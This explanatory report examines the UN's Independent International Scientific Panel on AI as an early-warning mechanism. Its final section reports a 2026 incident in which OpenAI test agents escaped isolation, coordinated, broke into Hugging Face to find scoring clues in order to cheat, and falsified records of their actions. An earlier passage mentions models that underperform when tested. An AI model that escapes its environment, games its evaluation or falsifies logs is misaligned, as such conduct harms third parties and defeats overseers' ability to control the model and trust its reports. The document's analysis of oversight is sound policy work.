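# A United Nations Early-Warning System for Frontier AI Risks and the Role of an Independent Scientific Panel

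## What is an early-warning mechanism, and why is one proposed for frontier AI?

An early-warning mechanism detects a danger, judges how serious it is, warns the people at risk and prepares them to respond. Governments run such mechanisms for tsunamis, storms, epidemics and famines, often jointly and often through the United Nations. Since 2023, UN advisers and diplomats have discussed a similar mechanism for the most capable AI systems. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN describes in the Panel's *FAQ* as an "early-warning system and evidence engine". Disaster agencies use the term "early-warning system" in a fairly exact sense, and by their standard the Panel performs only some of the functions of such a system.

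### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can do, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defines an agent in its preliminary report as a computer system that plans and acts on its own towards a goal, using whatever tools it has. Because the most capable models change over time, an early-warning mechanism tied to a fixed list of models would soon be out of date.

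A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a protected computer network. Its purpose is to find an ability before somebody uses it. Apollo Research (2025), which runs such tests, notes that most evaluations of frontier systems come from teams inside the AI companies or from outside testers, who often specialise in one danger, such as chemical or biological weapons.

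An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Safety engineers in other industries collect near misses because they tend to be more common than accidents and expose the same weaknesses. However, experts who met in London in February 2024 to review the UN's early proposals found it unclear what makes an incident an *AI* incident, according to the Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*. A self-driving car crash is as much a transport safety issue as an AI one, and AI can also amplify harms that exist without it, such as online misinformation.

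An alert is a message to those who may have to act that a danger has reached a defined level. Even an accurate report is not an alert if it is tied to no defined level and addressed to no one in particular.

### The four parts of a warning system

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) gives the standard definition in *Early warning system*. The table lists the definition's four parts, each with an example from a familiar hazard and a rough counterpart for AI.

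| Part | For a tsunami | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Which coasts flood, and how far inland | Which capabilities could lead to which harms |
| Monitoring and forecasting | Seismometers and sea-level gauges | Capability evaluations, reports of incidents and near misses |
| Communication of the warning | Messages from a regional centre to national centres, then to the public | An official message to governments and companies |
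| Preparedness to respond | Evacuation routes and drills | Officials who already know what they would do, and have the means to do it |

UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, coordinates the Pacific Tsunami Warning System, which links 46 states. The system's response to an earthquake in July 2025 shows how the parts of an early-warning mechanism work together. On the night of 29 to 30 July, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Ten minutes later, the system issued a first warning for the coasts most at risk, and national centres passed it on and activated evacuation plans, according to a UNESCO statement that EnviroNews Nigeria published as *Pacific Ocean tsunami*. Japan alone evacuated more than 1.9 million people, according to PreventionWeb, a disaster-reduction website.

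PreventionWeb credits the warning with saving countless lives. That is hard to check, since the British Geological Survey (BGS), in *Kamchatka earthquake highlights the advances in tsunami early warning systems* (2025), judged the impact small compared with the disasters of 2004 and 2011. The comparison with 2004 is better evidence. The Indian Ocean had no warning system when an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami on 26 December 2004. About 230,000 people died, some of them in Somalia, on the far side of the ocean, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Pacific tsunami shows the power of early warning systems*. A tsunami takes hours to cross that distance, so there was lead time, meaning time between a possible warning and the harm, but nobody had an arrangement for using it.

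UNDRR warns that the whole system could fail if one part fails or if the parts are poorly coordinated. Each part depends on the one before it. If each of the four parts works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole system works only about 66 per cent of the time. If one part is missing, the system does not work at all, even if the other three are perfect.

A tsunami warning system can fail in any of its four parts. If nobody has mapped the flood zone, officials cannot tell people how far to run. Without instruments, nobody knows a wave is coming until it arrives. A seismologist with perfect data but no link to the coast cannot warn anyone there, and a siren does little for people who have never learned what it means. In *Early warning system*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) calls the four parts equally important and adds that a system is effective only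 when people act on its warnings. WMO also counts disease outbreaks and technological accidents among the hazards that such systems can cover, so applying the scheme to AI is a fairly small extension.

One organisation need not run all four parts. Under the UN's plan to extend warnings to everyone, described in UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, different organisations lead on different parts. A scientific panel could therefore be a sound component of an AI warning system, but others would have to supply the remaining parts.

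### Four tasks that people run together

The word "warning" covers at least four distinct tasks.

- Assessing evidence means working out what has happened or could happen, and how sure one can be.
- Classifying a risk means placing it in an agreed category or on an agreed scale, so that two governments mean the same thing by "severe".
- Issuing an alert means telling particular people that the danger has reached a level at which they may have to act.
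- Declaring an emergency means that an authority formally changes what people may or must do, for instance by invoking special powers.

In July 2025 these were separate steps. Seismologists measured the earthquake. Warning centres classified coasts by threat and issued the alert, which led to evacuations in several countries. A state of emergency was declared in Russia's Sakhalin region in response to coastal flooding rather than to the alert.

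Assessing risks, issuing alerts, classifying events and declaring emergencies call for different people and different speeds. An assessment benefits from months of review and open disagreement among its authors. An alert may have to go out in minutes or days, on evidence that would not pass careful review. Classification needs rules agreed on before the event, because afterwards everyone can see whom a given level would embarrass. An emergency declaration imposes burdens on others, so it usually falls to someone with legal authority who is accountable to the public. Scientists who had to declare the emergency themselves might soften their findings to avoid the consequences, and governments that controlled the assessment might find less danger in the systems their own companies sell.

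Calling the Panel an early-warning system blurs these distinctions. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked it for evidence-based scientific assessments, in an annual report and in thematic briefs, which are short reports on single issues. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief dealt with a breach that summer, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the developer OpenAI was evaluating them. It appeared in September, after the breach had ended.

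### Why the idea spread to AI

The oldest argument for a shared mechanism is that AI's effects cross borders. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pointed out in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that companies deploy general-purpose AI in many countries at once, and that the decisions behind an incident may fall under several jurisdictions. If a developer in one country released a model that a criminal in another used against a hospital in a third, none of the three governments would see the whole sequence.

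One reasonable objection is that countries differ immensely in their exposure, and that where people use little AI there is little AI risk. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, who led research for the Advisory Body, makes this observation in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. It seems right for harms that come from using AI, such as biased decisions about welfare claims, where national monitoring may serve better than a global alarm. The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, or for an agent that escapes its operators' control, because a country can suffer those without having adopted AI.

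The second argument is that the signs of a dangerous AI system are likely to appear first inside the company that built it, in test results and activity logs. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake, by contrast, registers on instruments around the world, so no government can keep it private. Only a few companies build frontier AI. According to the Panel's findings, as reported by UN News (2026), companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and the two countries have an estimated 75 per cent and 15 per cent, respectively, of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. Participants at the 2024 London workshop noted that AI developers, unlike participants in international aviation, did not have to share information as a condition of entering the market.

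Most governments cannot fill the gap by testing models themselves. The Panel found that many countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. They have also had little part in talks on AI governance. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. A UN warning might be the only official one those 118 countries receive.

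Another reason for an early-warning mechanism is timing. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. One study that the Panel cited in July 2026 found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, each annual report would describe agents able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long as those in the previous report. This is a strong argument for continuous monitoring, but a weaker one for having the UN do it. The London workshop noted a tension between reaching legitimate international consensus and keeping up with the pace of AI development. Some of the discussion there favoured a more modest role, in which the UN would bring together the government institutes that test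 advanced AI.

### From the Advisory Body to resolution 79/325

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI. In its interim report eight weeks later, the body proposed seven functions for international AI governance (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023). One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies, which is close to a full warning system.

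The Advisory Body was more cautious about institutions in its final report, published in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly research digests and ad hoc reports on emerging issues, particularly new risks. It also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue at which governments could volunteer information about incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. It did not recommend an international AI agency, writing that nobody had yet made the case for a body with the power to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

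They were uneasy about stopping there. They wrote that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that wait for a threat to appear may be unable to respond in time. As a first step, they proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would watch for emerging threats. They also listed developments that might justify something stronger, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state.

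Governments took up the panel and the dialogue within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In paragraph 56, which the ITU reproduces in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, member states committed to setting up a scientific panel to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others.

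Governments took another eleven months to negotiate the details. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which Fournier-Tombs calls arduous because governments disagreed about AI and thought the stakes were high. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations began on 17 January 2025, a first full draft followed on 19 March, and delegates had reached their fifth reading by 12 May. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

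The resolution is narrower than the Advisory Body's plans and does not use the words "early warning". It confines the Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. It drops the quarterly digests and replaces ad hoc reports on new risks with thematic briefs. The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and the seven topics the Assembly listed for it do not include incident sharing.

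## What can the UN's scientific panel on AI do, and what can it not do?

The Panel can assess research on AI and publish its findings without any government's permission. It cannot make anyone give it information, and its mandate does not allow it to tell governments what to do. Both the freedom and the limits come from resolution 79/325, a four-page text, and from how the UN has carried it out.

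### What resolution 79/325 provides for

In its resolution, the UN General Assembly mainly asked the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel is to deliver them as one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, this makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the Panel wrote in July 2026 that the resolution provides for briefs "in addition to the annual report". The difference matters for early warning because briefs are the Panel's quickest product.

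The Panel's other channels to governments are scheduled, with at most three occasions a year. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its Co-Chairs may update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. Between these occasions, the Panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but the Assembly made no provision for an emergency meeting.

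The annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore write that nobody outside the AI companies verifies their safety tests, but not that governments should make verification compulsory. This distinction is hard to maintain. In July the Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which comes close to a recommendation. But when a journalist asked at the launch why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, the Co-Chairs replied that making recommendations was not their role, according to a United Nations transcript.

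The Panel interpreted its restriction to non-military AI as excluding autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. This boundary is awkward for a warning body because the same AI capability can serve both civilian and military purposes. A model that can break into a hospital's network may also be able to break into an air force's, but the Panel could assess only the risk to the hospital.

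The table compares these provisions with the four parts of an early-warning mechanism.

| Part | What the Panel can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Assess research on AI's capabilities and harms | Military uses, and findings that companies keep to themselves |
| Monitoring and forecasting | Read the test results and incident reports that others publish | Tests of its own, and a right to see data |
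| Communication of the warning | Publish reports and briefs, and address the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue | Alert levels, and named officials who must receive an alert |
| Preparedness to respond | Inform efforts to build up countries' AI expertise | Response plans, and anyone with a duty to act |

The Panel covers the first part fairly well, the second and third in part, and the fourth hardly at all.

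### How the UN chose the members

Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's FAQ. Guterres recommended 40 people for the 40 places, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them all.

The Assembly had told Guterres to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist.

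The journalist is Maria Ressa of the Philippines, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. On 3 March 2026 the members elected her Co-Chair together with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN Information Center in Washington. Their mandate may change sooner, because the Assembly may decide whether and how it continues during a review of the Global Digital Compact scheduled for 2027.

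### Independence, secretariat and donors

Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests as candidates and throughout their terms. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the July report came without declarations of individual members' interests. They point out that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of such declarations, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence. They want the Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency's more open practice. Dignum herself sat on the High-level Advisory Body that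 recommended creating the Panel.

Several people have raised concerns about members' interests. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, pointed out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026 that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". None of this shows that an interest changed a finding, and Tucker and colleagues stress that missing disclosures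 are not evidence of capture. But without published declarations, outsiders cannot check whether members' interests affect the Panel's findings. That would matter most if the Panel had to warn about a product made by a member's employer.

The Panel's support staff, or secretariat, comes from across the UN. Oweke writes that governments preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies rather than entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office still coordinates the secretariat, together with the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the scientific work and the office, which has its own policy mandate. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The resolution does not provide for government approval either,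 whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It asked Guterres to provide support "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. In the July report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations. Such donations can pay for an annual report, but they would be an unreliable way to fund permanent monitoring of frontier AI.

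### What the Panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue. Its members had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times since March. Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the report in about a month and a half, with figures through May. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

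The report also explains that the evidence dilemma arises because evidence about AI tends to arrive late. One cause is that careful studies take time. Bengio gave the example of research on AI and jobs, which takes a year or two, while the systems keep improving. Another is that tests become less informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Once models score almost perfectly on a test, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models may have memorised the answers during training. Others may recognise that they are being tested and perform below their ability, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

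Waiting for better evidence has risks, but so does acting on weak evidence. The Panel does not tell governments which risk to accept. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes ways to get evidence sooner, such as tracking how systems behave after release and collecting incident reports.

Most of these remedies depend on information that companies hold. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release, and no outside body verifies these thresholds.

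In one example from the Panel's report, the developer Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026. Advanced models had found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Restricting access was arguably the responsible choice, but Anthropic decided for itself what was too dangerous and who could use the model. The main sources the Panel cites are Anthropic's own announcement and an account by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

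Tucker and colleagues think the Panel is inconsistent because it criticises developers for assessing themselves and then relies on evidence from developers or people close to them. This seems only partly fair, because one of their examples, the estimate of how quickly AI agents' tasks are lengthening, comes from METR, a research organisation that does not build frontier models. They are more justified in asking the Panel to explain how it allows for the interests behind its sources.

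The Panel also lists examples of questions that it cannot yet answer with confidence:

- whether AI's gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies;
- how AI will affect jobs;
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemical and biological technology;
- how much energy, water and other resources AI consumes over its life cycle;
- what the full effects of the AI supply chain are;
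- whether existing governance instruments work;
- how AI affects people and societies over time.

The question about chemical and biological misuse is the most troubling one for a warning system. The Panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Because the Panel works from existing research, it has to wait for others to study that danger.

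### How the Panel records disagreement

The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It documents disagreements in outside research better than those among its own members. For example, it reports economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It also contrasts a US study, in which employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, with Danish data that show almost no effect.

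The Panel says its report represents "a broad consensus" among its members, and that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that this obscures differences one should expect among 40 experts. They want the Panel to publish competing views, explain how it handles minority views, and use standard terms for how confident it is in each finding.

Ressa said at the launch that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The search for agreement makes the findings hard to dismiss as alarmist, but it also makes the panel more likely to give no warning of a real danger. If eight of the 40 members saw a serious danger and the rest were unconvinced, governments might never hear of it.

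Bengio's remarks at the launch suggest how much the report can leave out. The report deals only briefly with the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Bengio described it at length and said that some people in AI companies thought it might be as close as 18 months to two years away. He did not know whether they were right, but he saw it as his role to warn that this could happen and that "we're not ready".

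### Is the Panel an early-warning system?

The UN's description is reasonable for dangers that build up slowly. An annual report can show governments, while they still have time to respond, that tests are losing their value or that control over AI is concentrating in a few firms. It also reaches every government at once, including those with no experts of their own.

The Panel is less able to warn of sudden dangers. Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model can shut down a power grid without human help. The Panel would learn of this only if the company published it, or if someone else found out and passed it on. Members would then have to judge the evidence and agree on a text, and much of the time to respond might be gone before they started.

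None of the resolution's 12 numbered paragraphs obliges a government or company to give the Panel information. The duties fall on the Secretary-General, the Panel's members and the candidates for membership. The Assembly only encouraged governments and companies to support the Panel through voluntary contributions. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, which could bring in useful tips, but a company could still stay silent. Ressa said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and "everyone else gets what they choose to share".

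One real advantage of the Panel is that it can choose its own subjects. In July it listed possible topics for briefs, which included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. After the Hugging Face breach, it produced a brief on loss of control by September, so it can change its plans within weeks.

### Would governments listen?

Even a prompt and accurate warning achieves little if governments ignore it. Oweke addresses this problem. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the arguments over the Panel firsthand.

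Oweke argues that a scientific body that advises governments needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy. It gains credibility by using rigorous methods and being free to publish evidence that governments dislike. It has legitimacy when governments believe that it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Having both is hard because too much government involvement can compromise the science, but scientists who work in complete isolation may produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant.

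The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, manage this tension with elaborate procedures. Governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while experts are responsible for the evidence. These procedures make assessments slow, taking six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES. The Panel has dropped most of them to gain speed and independence.

That choice was contentious. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger say in nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution". It does not explain how the Panel should review drafts or reach decisions, so the Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs must write and administer the rules. Oweke thinks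 the Panel's legitimacy will depend on how openly they do this and on whether the reports reflect diverse perspectives, and its credibility on how rigorously they select evidence and review drafts.

Governments already differ in what they want from the Panel. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom stressed independence and rigour, according to Digital Watch, while China called capacity-building a "core issue" and Iran asked for developing countries' voices to be heard. A warning about a frontier model might be independent and rigorous but still seem remote to a government whose main concern is having too little AI.

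In effect, the Co-Chairs partly answered Oweke at the July launch. A reporter suggested that the IPCC had spent decades describing the science without result, and asked whether the Panel should make recommendations. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth, as in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and that policy was the job of the Global Dialogue. Ressa added that avoiding recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". This is a good defence of the Panel's credibility, but it does less for its legitimacy, because governments that had no part in choosing the Panel's questions may feel free to disregard its findings.

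An earlier plan, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to secure both kinds of authority through the Panel's structure. The core experts would have had no direct ties to industry or government, and an Advisory Council would have approved their appointment. Companies and civil society would also have had advisory councils. The experts would have published reports twice a year, plus extra reports on timely topics.

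Thematic briefs make the balance even harder to strike. Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Some loss of scrutiny is unavoidable if a warning is to arrive in time, but a mistaken brief could reduce trust in the next one. The Assembly set no standard for how much checking a brief requires, so the Panel has to decide.

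## How did the Panel handle its first warning?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended. The brief reviewed the attack and gave an imprecise warning about more capable agents. OpenAI staff were best placed to warn Hugging Face in time, as some had noticed the first signs about 46 days before the break-in.

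### What the agents did

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack so that it can decide which safeguards they need. In July 2026 it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests in an environment isolated from the public internet. Some agents still got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they reached some internal data and copied four private collections of code.

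The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find clues about how OpenAI's software scored the tests, which would have helped them cheat. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

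### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates up to 26 August come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders |
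| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and switch it off | The responders, though their leaders miss the significance of the messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a likely link | Both companies |
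| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | The public, in outline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public, in detail |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | The public, now with the Panel's interpretation |

The Panel's brief came 118 days after the first signs. OpenAI took 56 of those days to disclose the incident and another 36 to publish a full account, and the Panel took the remaining 26 to produce its brief. For more than half of the 62 days between the disclosure and the brief, the Panel had no detailed public account to assess.

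OpenAI's main problem was that its warnings did not reach people who understood what they meant. Its monitoring worked. Staff saw something wrong in May, the monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, and responders found a serious compromise on 5 July. The responders closed the gaps they knew about, reported a flaw to the maker of the affected software, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

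Meanwhile, Hugging Face had found the breach but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after its announcement, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident only after another alarm on 19 July and an exchange of evidence the next day.

The Panel had given a general warning before the attack. In its preliminary report of 1 July, as summarised in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), it wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. OpenAI had by then held such evidence for about five weeks without publishing it, and nothing in the Panel's mandate obliged the company to share it.

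### What the Panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI built its analysis around three conditions that, according to Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio, researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control. An agent must have a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what people intended. It must also be capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment must allow it to. In the Panel's press release, Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

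The incident fits this scheme quite well. The agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had not intended, they had the skill to break into a well-defended company, and OpenAI's test environment had gaps. But the incident does not quite meet the Panel's definition of loss of control, which is that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, because people did stop these agents. For more than a week OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop, but it halted the tests soon after the alarm of 19 July and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

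On its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents the incident as an unusually clear real-life warning of one way people could lose control of AI. The Panel treats it as established that agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps. It presents the idea that the same mechanisms could put more capable agents beyond human control as conjecture. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It notes that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others find them highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood exists.

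It also does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, since stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. This reasoning is sound but supports only a modest conclusion. The press release goes further, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident is weak evidence for so broad a claim, especially as OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for its public products, which it says would have detected the attack. But the most capable models exist inside companies before anyone else can use them, so weak protection in internal tests is itself a danger.

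The Panel's most useful finding for an early-warning mechanism is that a failure at one company can harm others, including companies abroad, and that any one organisation or country sees too few incidents to recognise every new pattern. As its mandate requires, the Panel made no recommendations. It described incident reporting, independent scrutiny and other practices from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider.

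### Where the evidence came from

The Panel worked from disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Its own contribution was the interpretation.

| Part of the story | Main source | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs from May to early July, and OpenAI's response | OpenAI | METR did not investigate OpenAI's response or check its report |
| The break-in itself | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies were describing their own failures |
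| The agents' numbers, messages and reasoning | METR | METR used data that OpenAI supplied |
| What the incident implies for more capable agents | The Panel | No one can yet test it |

METR was independent, but it worked within limits that OpenAI set. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

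METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. Its staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on the company's invitation is still in a weaker position than an air accident investigator, who has a legal right to examine the wreckage.

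For early warning, the biggest gap is in the period before July. The most important question is when somebody could have raised the alarm, and the answer depends almost entirely on what OpenAI chose to say about itself. OpenAI's account seems fairly candid, because it records several missed chances. But on the day of publication, Forlini (2026) noted in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

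### The case against the brief

The most detailed criticism came on 6 October from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Tucker and Dignum had already faulted the Panel's July report for omitting members' declarations of interest. Their new article criticises the Panel's choice of case, framing, treatment of liability and lack of transparency.

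Critics ask why the Panel picked this incident and why it presented it as a problem of AI agents. They see the breach as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve agents. The Panel partly agrees. It said in its press release that the "immediate lesson" was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". But hundreds of programs also shared discoveries and divided up the work, which does not happen in ordinary security failures. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The Panel's choice seems defensible, but loss of control was not among the topics for briefs that it had listed in July, so it is reasonable to ask how it chose.

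The complaint about framing is stronger. Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel shifts blame from the company to the model by using phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the software service the agents took over). The Panel anticipated this objection and states in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". But it breaks its own rule when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, which attributes a motive to them. A reader in a ministry who skipped the disclaimer could easily conclude that the agents were to blame.

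Eryk Salvaggio had raised a similar objection in July. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argued that the preliminary report's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train the models. The disclaimer in the brief partly addresses that objection, but the repeated criticism suggests that the Panel should name the responsible people and companies more often.

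Tucker and colleagues go too far when they say that technically the system did not fail. They reason that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. This may well be right, but a system that takes harmful shortcuts towards its goal, against its developer's wishes, is more or less what researchers mean by a misaligned one. The model can be misaligned and the company careless at the same time. The real disagreement is about whether governments should concentrate on misalignment or carelessness, and the critics reasonably argue that carelessness is easier to regulate.

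Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of "sidelining" liability in favour of technical fixes, and argue that corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act without invoking contested catastrophes. But the passages they quote show that the Panel does discuss civil liability. It calls liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, considers how insurers could encourage safer conduct, and lists difficulties such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. A fairer complaint would be that the Panel gives liability too little emphasis. Since the Panel may not prescribe policy, it could not have recommended liability rules anyway, and a lawsuit after the event would not have warned Hugging Face.

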